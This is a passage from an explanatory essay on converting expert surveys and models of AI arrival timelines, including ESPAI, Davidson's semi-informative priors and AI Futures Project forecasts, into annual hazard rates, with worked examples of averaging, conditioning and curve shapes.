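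The mean HLMI curve does not slow down until after 2047, because individual respondents expect the annual rate to rise. The median fixed-probabilities respondent's answers imply a hazard of 2.1% a year over the first five years and 5.4% a year between the dates given for 50% and 90%. These rising individual rates seem to offset the effect of disagreement between respondents for about a generation, after which the sceptics dominate the average.

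Averaging experts' annual rates gives a different result from averaging their forecasts and then converting to a rate. If two experts' rates are 10% and 1%, the average rate is 5.5%, which gives an even chance of arrival within 12.6 years. The average of their forecasts reaches 50% only after 18 years, which converts to a rate of 3.8%. Averaging their median dates, about 7 and 69 years away, gives 38 years and a rate of 1.8%.

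The ESPAI wordings show the same effect on a small scale. The two groups' rates for HLMI are 4.1% and 2.0%, which average to about 3.1%, slightly more than the 2.9% that the combined curve implies.

A funder who gives the two experts equal credence should average their probabilities first and convert the result to an annual probability afterwards. The fast expert puts the chance that the old trends still hold in year 30 at 5% and the slow expert puts it at 74%, so the funder should count a benefit due then at 40% of its value. Averaging the experts' annual probabilities gives a constant 5.5%, which would count the benefit at 19%. Converting the 50% date of the averaged forecast gives a constant 3.8%, which would count it at 32%. The second method averages and converts in the right order, but it still understates the chance that the trends survive until distant benefits arrive.

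### Arguments for each method

That calculation is the best argument for the mean. If a user is uncertain about which expert to believe, the average of the experts' probabilities is the user's own probability, and it gives the correct expected value for any benefit. The objection is that some survey answers are careless. Grace and colleagues had to discard hundreds of answers that gave a lower probability of arrival by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible, and some careless answers must remain in the data. The mean gives a careless 0% or 100% the same weight as a considered answer.

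The median is resistant to such answers. Adamczewski's only stated reason for choosing it is a convenience: taking the median probability at each date gives the same curve as taking the median date at each probability. But by resisting outliers, the median also discards information. If a third expert with a constant 3% hazard joins the pair above, the three curves never cross, so the median forecast is the third expert's at every date. Its hazard would stay at 3% even if the fast expert moved from 10% to 50%. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low".

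Levermore (2023) provides a little evidence on how medians perform, by scoring the 2016 round's median forecasts for narrow tasks, such as individual games and translation tasks. By Levermore's count, the experts had expected nine milestones by early 2023, and ten had happened. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, was 0.21, while answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Levermore calls the result fairly good, and shifting all the forecasts later or sooner by a factor of 1.5 would have made the score worse. However, forecasts up to seven years ahead are weak evidence about a curve that runs to 2103, and the exercise does not compare the median with the mean.

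Averaging dates does not work on these data. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years, so one such reply among 200 adds half a million years to the mean. The mean answer for the time until a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. Adamczewski illustrates it with two forecasts of 1% and 10%, which have an ordinary mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric one falls to 1.0%. This is sensible if the person who says 0.1% has good reasons. In ESPAI, however, so many fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in any given year that the combined forecast collapses to one or the other. The analyst can cap the extremes first, but the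 cap then determines the answer. A cap at about 10% and 90% roughly reproduces the ordinary mean, and Adamczewski considers that cap too severe because the survey asked about 10% and 90% chances.

Averaging hazard rates has a similar weakness. It is the same as taking the geometric mean of the survival probabilities, so a single respondent who is certain of arrival by some date raises the combined probability for that date to 100%.

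Adamczewski argues for pooling HLMI with FAOL, partly because readers will remember only one number and will pick one if given two. Of 20 papers he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL; six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so they cannot object to merging wordings in principle. But the pooled 50% date of 2073 is far from both the HLMI date of 2047 and the FAOL date of 2116, and a user who knows which question matches the decision has no reason to mix in the other. If the two groups of respondents had different events in mind, the pooled curve does not forecast either event.

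### Reporting a range

A model of spending or risk requires a probability for each year, and the mean is the better default because it gives the probability that an even-handed user should hold. Comparing the result with one based on the median shows how much it depends on a minority with extreme views. None of the arguments settles which question to use, so a single rate from this survey gives a false impression of precision. The table shows how much the funder's weight for a benefit due 30 years after the survey varies with the version of the forecast, using a constant hazard in each case.

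| Version of the 2023 forecast | Years to 50% | Implied rate | Weight of a benefit in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 17 | 4.1% | 29% |
| HLMI, both wordings | 24 | 2.9% | 42% |
| HLMI, fixed years | 34 | 2.0% | 54% |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 50 | 1.4% | 66% |
| FAOL, both wordings | 93 | 0.75% | 80% |

A reasonable practice is to run the model at 0.75% and at 2.9%, name the question behind each rate, and add 1.4% if readers need a middle case. If the decision is the same at both rates, the question wording does not affect it. If the decision differs, the user has to choose whether HLMI or FAOL is the better stand-in for transformative AI, and should do so before checking which rate favours the project. For HLMI, a model that can take a different rate in each period should use 2.9% until 2047 and 1.5% afterwards.

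This range covers only differences between summaries of the group, and individual researchers differ much more. Adamczewski estimates that the middle half of respondents put the chance of arrival by 2048 between 1% and 60%, which means yearly rates from 0.04% to 3.7%. The narrow 95% band around the average curve in the survey's charts measures uncertainty about the mean, not this spread, and it would shrink with more respondents even if they disagreed just as much.

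Adamczewski recommends that even a one-sentence summary give two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of a single median year. Two points also help with the conversion because they show whether the rate is rising or falling. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Grace says that closer study is often a better response to the forecasts than acting on the exact numbers.

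## Choosing the year to count from

Survey respondents count from the day they answer, but a model that uses their forecasts usually starts later. The 2023 ESPAI forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Someone who uses it in 2026 has to decide how to account for the three years that have passed without HLMI.

### Using an old forecast

One option is to keep the forecast's date and probability but count from 2026. This shortens the period from 24 years to 21, so the implied rate rises from 2.9% to 3.3% a year.

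The alternative is to keep the rate. Under a constant hazard, three years without arrival leave the hazard at 2.9%, but less time remains before 2047. The chance of HLMI by then is 1 − e^(−0.0289 × 21), or about 45%, and the 50% date moves to 2050. The general rule for updating a forecast after s years without arrival gives the same answer:

F(t, given no arrival by s) = [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

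With a constant hazard, the 2023 forecast implied an 8.3% chance of arrival by 2026. Subtracting 8.3 percentage points from both the forecast's 50% and the total of 100% leaves 41.7 out of 91.7, which is again 45%.

Keeping the rate assumes that the forecasters have learned nothing since 2023 except that HLMI has not arrived. If we keep the date instead, we assume that they would still say "50% by 2047" today because other news has exactly offset the three years without HLMI. To raise the probability from 45% back to 50%, that news only has to be about 1.2 times as likely if HLMI arrives by 2047 as if it does not.

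In the 2016 round of ESPAI, the 50% date for HLMI was 2061. Six years later, the rule that keeps the date would still have given 2061, and the rule that keeps the rate would have given 2067. The 2022 round gave about 2060, close to the first rule's date. The 2023 round gave 2047, earlier than either rule could have given.

A new forecast is better than either rule because forecasters can take account of everything that has happened, including the fact that transformative AI has not arrived. But the newest forecast may be about a different milestone. The LEAP panel, for example, answered in spring 2026 but used its own definition of AGI. A user then has to judge whether the three years of news missing from the older forecast matter more than the change of definition.

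Without a fresh forecast, keeping the rate is the safer default, since it adds only a fact that the user knows. The choice hardly matters for distant dates. A funder would count a benefit 30 years after 2026 at 42% of its value with the lower rate and 37% with the higher one. The difference is much larger when the forecast date is near. If a forecaster said in 2025 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, someone using that forecast in 2028 would get 13.9% a year by keeping the rate and 34.7% by keeping the date. Keeping the date would give 69% in 2029 and no figure at all from 2030 on.

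### If the hazard is not constant

Conditioning on transformative AI not having arrived leaves the implied annual rate unchanged only if the hazard is constant. The table compares three curves that all reach 50% in 2047 and therefore had the same implied rate in 2023, 2.9%. On one, the hazard grows in proportion to the time since 2023, and on another it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of that time.

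| Hazard after 2023 | Chance of arrival by 2026, seen from 2023 | Chance by 2047, given no arrival by 2026 | Implied rate from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1.1% | 49.5% | 3.2% |
| Constant | 8.3% | 45.5% | 2.9% |
| Falling | 21.7% | 36.1% | 2.1% |

Someone who believed in the rising hazard never expected HLMI by 2026, so its absence barely changes the forecast, and nearly all of the original 50% remains. Under the falling hazard, HLMI was most likely to arrive in the early years, which have now passed. The averaged HLMI curve from 2023 is close to a constant hazard until 2047, so 2.9% is a fair figure for it.

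### The start or the end of the year

"By 2033" can mean by the first day of 2033 or by the last. For a model that starts on 1 January 2026, the first reading gives seven years and the second gives eight. A 50% forecast implies a rate of 9.9% a year over seven years, or 8.7% over eight. The difference is smaller for a 50% chance by 2047, where the two readings give 3.3% and 3.2%.

The model's starting point can be just as vague. If the model starts at the end of 2026, the start of 2033 is six years away and the end is seven, so the two readings give 11.6% and 9.9%. Depending on the start and end dates chosen, the same forecast can give anything from 8.7% to 11.6%. A user who can't find out what a forecaster meant should at least write down which day the model starts on and which day the forecast refers to. Davidson specifies both. His "AGI by 2036" means by the end of 2036, given no AGI by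 the end of 2020, which makes 16 years. Subtracting his report's publication year from 2036 would give 15.

### Counting from 1956

The methods so far all need someone's opinion about when AI will arrive. Davidson's semi-informative priors start instead from the beginning of AI research. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that launched the field. Since then, this person has learned only how many researchers and how much computing power went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI yet. The method estimates the probability this person should now assign to AGI.

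In the simplest version, every calendar year is a trial with the same chance of success, p. Nobody knows p, so the isolated person spreads belief over all its possible values. Let f be the *first-trial probability*, the chance the person gives to success in the very first year. Davidson's usual choice makes the weight on each value of p proportional to

(1 − p)^(1/f − 2)

and the average of p under these weights is f. If the true chance is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Bayes' rule says to multiply the old weights by this probability, which gives

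(1 − p)^(1/f + n − 2)

This is the same expression with 1/f + n where 1/f stood before. The average of p, which is the annual probability for the next year, is therefore

q = 1/(1/f + n)

It falls over time for the same reason that an average of experts with different rates falls.

Davidson's central value for f is 1/300. With 2026 counted as a failure, n is 70 if the trials begin in 1956, and the chance for the next year is 1 in 370, or 0.27%. He also considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. With that start, n is 26 and the chance is 1 in 326, or 0.31%. The table applies the formula to other values of f.

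| First-trial probability f | Next-year chance at the end of 2026, counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 0.79% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 0.31% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.10% |

The start year matters a lot for someone who expected quick success but very little for someone who did not. Someone who put the chance of success at 1/300 a year would not be surprised by either 26 or 70 years of failure.

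For several years ahead, the yearly chances of failure multiply and most of the terms cancel. The chance of no AGI in the next m years is

(1/f + n − 1) / (1/f + n − 1 + m)

With f at 1/300 and 64 failures by 2020, the chance of no AGI in the next 16 years is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. The formula also gives the median remaining wait, which is 1/f + n − 1 years. At the end of 2026, this median is 369 years for f = 1/300 and 71 years for Laplace's rule.

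Davidson considers counting from 5000 BC, because people have arguably been trying to automate their work for that long. Ancient years brought far less technological progress than modern ones, so he gives them less weight. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the almost 7,000 years before 1956 count as only about 140 to 220 failed trials. With f at 1/300, including them lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to about 3%.

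A further input controls how fast the estimate falls. In the general formula, n is divided by a number v, which Davidson calls the number of *virtual successes*:

q = 1/(1/f + n/v)

The formulas above use v = 1, Davidson's usual choice. He tests other values by considering how repeated failures should change an initial estimate of 1 in 100. With v at 0.1, 50 failures lower the estimate to 1 in 600, which he finds far too large a change for an unsurprising result. With v at 10, even 100 failures lower it only to 1 in 110, which he finds too small a change. As v grows without limit, the model approaches a constant hazard, with q staying at f. Davidson rejects that case because he thinks 10,000 years of failed effort should make anyone less hopeful than at the start.

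### What is wrong with Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule sets f at one half because it treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years, although Davidson thinks anyone could have known in 1956 that such ambitious projects rarely succeed so fast. The early optimism also raises later estimates, including the rule's 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

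The rule's forecast also depends on the length of a trial. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade drops from 91% to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%. Davidson avoids this by choosing f to suit the trial's length. If one first fixes the chance of success over, say, 20 years, shorter trials get a smaller f and the forecast stays the same.

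Under Open Philanthropy's forum post announcing the report, a reader defended Laplace's rule, pointing out that the people at Dartmouth really were very optimistic and that the length of a trial stops mattering after a few decades. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, the rule gives about a 10% chance of it by 2036, whether each trial is a year or a day. Davidson answered that the length stops mattering only once the rule implies that AGI should already exist. Under the same assumption about 2028, his own central estimate was about 4%.

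He also gave an argument that does not depend on what anyone believed in 1956. Suppose a person starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and an 80% belief in Laplace's rule. The rule assigns such a high probability to early success that the lack of AGI by 2020 raises the belief in impossibility above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 1.6%. If the person replaces Laplace's f of one half with a more pessimistic 1/100, the belief in impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is higher, at 6.3%.

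The reader's best point was that a low f may count the decades of failure to build AGI twice, since those failures may be the only reason we think of AGI as very ambitious. Davidson thought it would have been fair to call AGI very ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failures may have made his range for f too low.

### Where 1/300 comes from

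The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input, and there is no direct way to measure it. Davidson looked at four groups of comparable cases.

| Comparison | Reasoning | Suggested f |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years, but the list omits failures | Above 1/3000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic |
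| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | About ten were under way, and he expected less than one within ten years | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures is solved each year | About 1/170 |

He considers the research fields the most relevant comparison. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. He calls all four arguments fairly weak, settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and says that one could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. A value of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years of effort.

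A summary can give the wrong value of f, so it is safer to check the report. Epoch AI's explainer gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability, but 4% is his calendar-year result for 2036. Entering 4% in the formula would give 1.05% for the year after 2026, about four times the correct figure.

### Researchers and computing power as trials

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort when the number of researchers is growing fast. Davidson's second version therefore defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work done by AI researchers. He derives this from a standard economic model in which research raises the level of technology, with limits on how much past progress speeds up later progress. In this model, if every 1% rise in the level of technology has the same chance of producing AGI, so does every 1% rise in cumulative research.

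He chooses f for these trials by assuming that the calendar-year forecast would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. AI has grown faster, at about 11% a year over two decades by his preferred measure, the number of peer-reviewed papers.

When cumulative research grows 4.3% a year, it rises by 1% about 4.2 times a year. At 11% growth, it does so about 10.5 times, so each year of AI research counts as roughly 2.5 years at the slower rate. The 64 failures up to 2020 become 159, which lowers the estimate, but the 16 years to 2036 become 40, which raises it by more. The chance of AGI by 2036 therefore rises from 4% to 8%. If 11% growth continues, the annual probability at the end of 2026 is about 0.52%.

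In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single AI system. Davidson needs to know how many such increases equal a given amount of research. He bases one estimate on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings while cumulative research roughly doubled, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. He also tries estimates from biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain does by age 30.

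The forecast then depends on future spending. Davidson assumes that computing becomes a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and that the largest training run by then costs between $100 million and $100 billion. The table gives his results for AGI by the end of 2036.

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more cumulative research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
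| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The central combination starts with 30% weight on each definition and 10% on AGI being impossible, then shifts weight away from the versions that gave AGI the highest probability of arriving by 2020. It implies an average hazard of 0.52% a year from the end of 2020 to 2036, with a range from 0.06% to 1.2%. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100 is 20%, which implies about 0.2% a year after 2036. The earlier rate is higher because he expects research and computing to grow unusually fast until 2036.

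His report also gives an update for the case where AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, which was hypothetical in 2021 and now applies. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of that drop comes from having 11 years left instead of 16, and the rest comes from a lower average rate, 0.43% a year instead of 0.52%.

### Objections to the model

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who wrote one of the report's three academic reviews, questioned whether AI research resembles a series of independent trials. A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, argued more bluntly that early attempts at any particular invention have almost no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. For example, thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric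 light bulb in hundreds of years of trying.

Another commenter replied that Edison found a filament by testing thousands of materials, each with about the same chance of working. The first commenter agreed that this was true of Edison's own experiments but noted that they came at the end of nearly a century of work on electric light. This seems right, and it means that a constant p is least plausible over long periods like those Davidson applies it to.

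Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but doubts that it affects the result much. He built versions of the model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so the chance of success is tiny at first, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. Keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%, he found a 5.4% chance by 2036 with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% in the simple model. The results are close because these versions do not assume how many achievements are still missing, and after 64 years perhaps only one is. Someone who knows that several independent breakthroughs remain should give a much lower probability, but the isolated person does not know this.

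Another reviewer objected to using a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin one knows nothing about both get 50%, although one might want to bet on them differently. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted probability estimates and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Davidson answered with an example in which investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted estimates, one puts AGI near and four put it far away. Investing then has the lower expected value, 0.6 against 1, but the reviewer's rule selects it because its worst-case regret is 1, compared with 2 for not investing.

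He kept a single probability because he wanted to begin with the simplest analysis, and because comparing decision rules would require a model of actions and payoffs. One averaged probability for each year is enough for a funder who maximises expected value, but a more cautious funder needs the whole range, from 0.06% to 1.2%.

The same reviewer worried about events missing from the model, such as a government hostile to AI research or an attack on a country that seemed about to build AGI. Davidson accepted that the report probably omits such considerations and called it one perspective on the question. The reviewers also complained about the decimal place in a draft's final figure, 7.3%. The published report mostly gives 8%, and Davidson says there that nothing beyond one significant figure is meaningful.

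### Evidence from progress itself

The isolated person never hears what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving or what AI researchers expect. This is the largest omission, and Davidson makes it deliberately so that the result can serve as a starting point to which a user adds the other evidence.

In 2021 he thought that some of the evidence missing from his model supported lower probabilities and some supported higher ones. He thought the model's probabilities for the next few years were too high because the best systems were far from AGI. For example, AI was not close to human performance at running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research. Expert surveys, however, gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than his model did. His judgement about the systems of 2021 is out of date, so a user in 2026 should not carry it over.

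The formula does not account for progress in AI. With f at 1/300, the annual probability fell from 1 in 364 at the end of 2020 to 1 in 370 at the end of 2026, and it would have fallen by the same amount if AI had made no progress in those six years. In the versions based on research and computing power, faster growth in effort changes the probability, but what that effort achieves does not.

From the end of 2026, the calendar-year model gives a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2047, or odds of about 1 to 18. The 2023 ESPAI forecast for HLMI, adjusted for three years without arrival, gives 45%, or odds of about 5 to 6. Ignoring the difference between AGI and HLMI, moving from the model's forecast to the survey's requires evidence that the model leaves out and that is about 15 times as likely if the milestone arrives by 2047 as if it does not. A user who thinks recent progress is evidence that strong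 can use the survey's 2.9% a year. A user who thinks the progress is only three times as likely if the milestone arrives by 2047 gets a 15% chance by then, or 0.75% a year. Using 0.27% as the annual probability in 2026 assumes that recent progress is not evidence either way.

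## Choosing the shape of the distribution

After setting a probability, a date and a start year, the user then chooses how to spread the probability over the years. Two people can agree on a 50% chance within 20 years and still give probabilities for the first year that differ by a factor of more than 80.

The *Weibull* curve shows the effect clearly, because one parameter changes its shape while the median stays put:

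S(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/20)^k)

At t = 20 the bracket equals 1, so S is 50% whatever the value of k. The hazard is

h(t) = (ln 2 · k/20) · (t/20)^(k − 1)

The hazard rate falls over time if the shape parameter k is below 1, rises if k is above 1, and stays at 3.47% a year if k is 1.

| k | Hazard | Arrival in the first year | Within 10 years | Within 40 years | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
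| 0.5 | Falling | 14% | 39% | 62% | 83 years |
| 1 | Constant | 3.4% | 29% | 75% | 29 years |
| 2 | Rising | 0.17% | 16% | 94% | 21 years |

The funder's benefit in year 10 counts for 61% of its value under the falling hazard, 71% under the constant one and 84% under the rising one. For the benefit in year 30, the weights are 43%, 35% and 21%, in the same order. No single shape gives the lowest weight to both early and late benefits, so a funder cannot be cautious simply by picking a pessimistic shape.

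### Beliefs behind each shape

A constant hazard suits someone who thinks transformative AI depends on a breakthrough that could come at any time. Daniel Kokotajlo considers a similar idea in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which presents the forecasting model the AI Futures Project built after *AI 2027*. He asks whether to treat new paradigms as having a percentage chance per year of changing the pace of progress.

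A forecaster who believes that computing power, data and research are accumulating would expect the hazard to rise, because each year's attempt is better than the last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support. It fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability, tested each curve on data it had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, driven by reasoning models. However, faster progress raises the hazard only if the milestone is within reach, and the four trends do not show how far away it is.

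The hazard also rises if several things have to happen in turn. Suppose AI needs two breakthroughs, the second can only come after the first, and each has a constant hazard r while people are working on it. Then

S(t) = e^(−rt)(1 + rt) and h(t) = r²t/(1 + rt)

The hazard starts at zero, because nobody can complete both steps instantly, and climbs towards r as it becomes likely that only one step remains. For a median of 20 years, r must be 8.4% a year. The chance of arrival in the first year is then 0.33%, and the hazard reaches 5.3% in year 20.

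A falling hazard comes from doubt about whether the current approach will work at all. Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that it will, with a hazard of 20% a year if it does and 1% if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall hazard starts at 12.4% a year. After ten years without success, the forecaster is much less confident in the current approach, and the overall hazard has fallen to 4.5%. The arithmetic is the same as for averaging the forecasts of several people who disagree.

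Many forecasters with short timelines expect the current approach to get steadily closer to transformative AI for some years, but expect a long wait for another approach if it fails. These beliefs imply a hazard that rises to a peak and then falls.

Uncertainty about the speed of progress stretches the late tail further. In its August 2026 update, AI Futures Project estimates when companies will reach the *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of Kokotajlo's methods starts from *AI 2027*, which put this milestone at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after the scenario's publication, and stretches that interval to match the actual pace of progress. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. If we extend the calculation to other speeds,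 the date is seven months earlier than the mid-2027 estimate at full speed, 14 months later at half speed, and more than four and a half years later at quarter speed. Even if faster and slower progress are equally likely, the late dates spread out much more than the early ones.

### Three families of curves

The hazard rate of a Weibull distribution can rise or fall over time, but it cannot do both. If the shape parameter k is above 1, the hazard grows without limit, which is a strong claim about the distant future, and if k is below 1, it falls towards zero.

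The hazard of a *gamma* distribution also moves in only one direction, but it levels off. The two-breakthrough curve is a gamma, and its hazard never exceeds 8.4% a year. Other gammas have a hazard that starts high and falls toward a floor above zero. ESPAI fitted a gamma to each respondent's answers, so no fitted curve can have a hazard that rises and later falls, even if the respondent believed it would.

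The *lognormal*, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, allows the hazard to rise to a peak and then fall. It arises when the wait is a distance divided by a speed and each is uncertain by some factor, as in Kokotajlo's calculation. With a median of 20 years and a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm, the annual hazard is 0.45% after one year, peaks at 4.2% after about 12 years, and falls to 3.2% by year 40 and 2.0% by year 100. A constant hazard with the same median gives almost the same weight to a benefit in year 30 (35%, compared with 34% for the lognormal), but a much higher chance of arrival in the first year (3.4%, compared with 0.14%).

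### Rates between the stated points

When a forecast gives two or more points, the user can read much of the shape from them before choosing any family.

1. Turn each point into a survival probability S and a number of years t from the start. Add the starting point, where t is 0 and S is 100%.
2. For each pair of neighbouring points, compute the average hazard between them as for the ESPAI curves, −ln(S2/S1)/(t2 − t1). This is the *interval rate*.
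3. If the interval rates are similar, use one rate throughout. If they are not, use each rate within its own interval.
4. Fit a smooth curve only if the model needs more detail inside a long interval, or dates beyond the last point.

In a forecast that AI Futures Project published on 30 December 2025, Eli Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Those dates are 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years from the start of 2026.

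- From the start to mid-2027, the rate is −ln(0.9/1)/1.5, or 7.0% a year.
- From mid-2027 to mid-2032, it is −ln(0.5/0.9)/5, or 11.8% a year.
- From mid-2032 to 2085, it is −ln(0.1/0.5)/52.5, or 3.1% a year.

The hazard rises and then drops to about a quarter of its peak. No Weibull can follow it. The formula for the k that joins two points is

k = ln(ln S2/ln S1)/ln(t2/t1)

The first two points give a k of 1.3, which means the hazard rises, but the last two give 0.54, which means it falls. A lognormal has roughly the right form but cannot pass through all three points either, because the gap between the 50% and 90% dates is too large compared with that between the 10% and 50% dates. Three separate rates reproduce the forecast exactly and are easy to use in a spreadsheet, but they make the hazard jump at mid-2027 and mid-2032, when Lifland presumably expects nothing special to happen.

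The group's model, run with Lifland's inputs, put the 50% date in late 2030 and the 90% date in 2062. Lifland moved both dates later, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. The model's interval rate after its median was about 5% a year, and the adjustment lowered the rate in the tail by about two-fifths.

### The forecasts of 2026

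AI Futures Project updated its forecasts several times in 2026, so they show both how one group's rates differ between near and distant years and how quickly the group can revise them. The forecasts use three milestones: the Automated Coder, the *Superhuman AI Researcher* and *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI). The Superhuman AI Researcher is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. TED-AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. It is the closest of the three to transformative AI.

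In January, according to AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for TED-AI was January 2035, about four years later than Kokotajlo's. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. AI agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected, and the doubling time for the length of coding tasks they can complete looked shorter than before. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2028, according to a reader's comment on that month's update from AI Futures Project.

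| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 14% a year |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 22% a year |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | 31% a year |

A rising hazard makes the implied annual rate go up as time passes, so part of such an increase could have been in the forecast from the beginning. But the hazard in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast did not rise this steeply. At the end of 2025 he gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. If both figures refer to TED-AI, the average annual rates were 9% in 2026, 15% from then until his median in December 2030, and 11% from that date to the end of 2050. Most of the increase to 31% therefore came from news about AI.

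The shape also affects how to interpret small changes in a forecast. The same reader asked why Kokotajlo's chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23% despite strong new models. Another reader replied that a two-point change in the probability of an unprecedented event means nothing. But if the 25% dates from April, four months without TED-AI should have lowered it. With a constant hazard, it would have fallen to 20% by mid-August, so 23% is slightly higher than the April forecast implied. With a hazard rising in proportion to time, it would have fallen only to 24%, so 23% is slightly lower than implied. The second reader still has a point about precision, because Kokotajlo's August median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was a month later than for TED-AI, although an AI that matches top experts at everything should also be able to do AI research.

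The August forecasts still had long tails. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The model's estimates were 70% and nearly 90%, which he considered too confident. For the Superhuman AI Researcher, the reader quoted 10%, 50% and 90% dates from the group's website. Those dates come from a version of the model that estimates progress from how much AI speeds up programmers.

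| Forecast | Stated points | Interval rates per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, Automated Coder, December 2025 | 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, 90% by 2085 | 7%, 12%, 3% |
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI, around January 2026 | 9% by the end of 2026, 50% by December 2030, 94% by the end of 2050 | 9%, 15%, 11% |
| Halstead, Automated Coder, August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | 27%, 14% |
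| Model version, Superhuman AI Researcher, August 2026 | 10% by April 2027, 50% by November 2028, 90% by September 2036 | 16%, 37%, 21% |

Every forecast in the table has a lower rate in its last interval than in the one before. In the three with an early 9% or 10% point, the rate rises before it falls.

The near-term rate jumped in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. There are 1.14 years between 10 November 2026 and the start of 2028, so the lower figure implies a hazard of −ln(0.65)/1.14, or 0.38 a year, and the higher one implies 0.92. These hazards correspond to annual probabilities of 31% and 60%.

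The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November had been under 4% in the group's most aggressive model-based forecast. In the simulations that matched it, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth than in most of those simulations.

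They also used several simple extrapolations, which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Someone who trusted these methods equally would have a low hazard for the first half of 2027 and a very high one for the following year. If mid-2028 passed without such an AI, the methods would all have been wrong, and that person should return to something like the slower forecasts the group held before rather than keep expecting arrival within months.

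### Extending a near-term rate for decades

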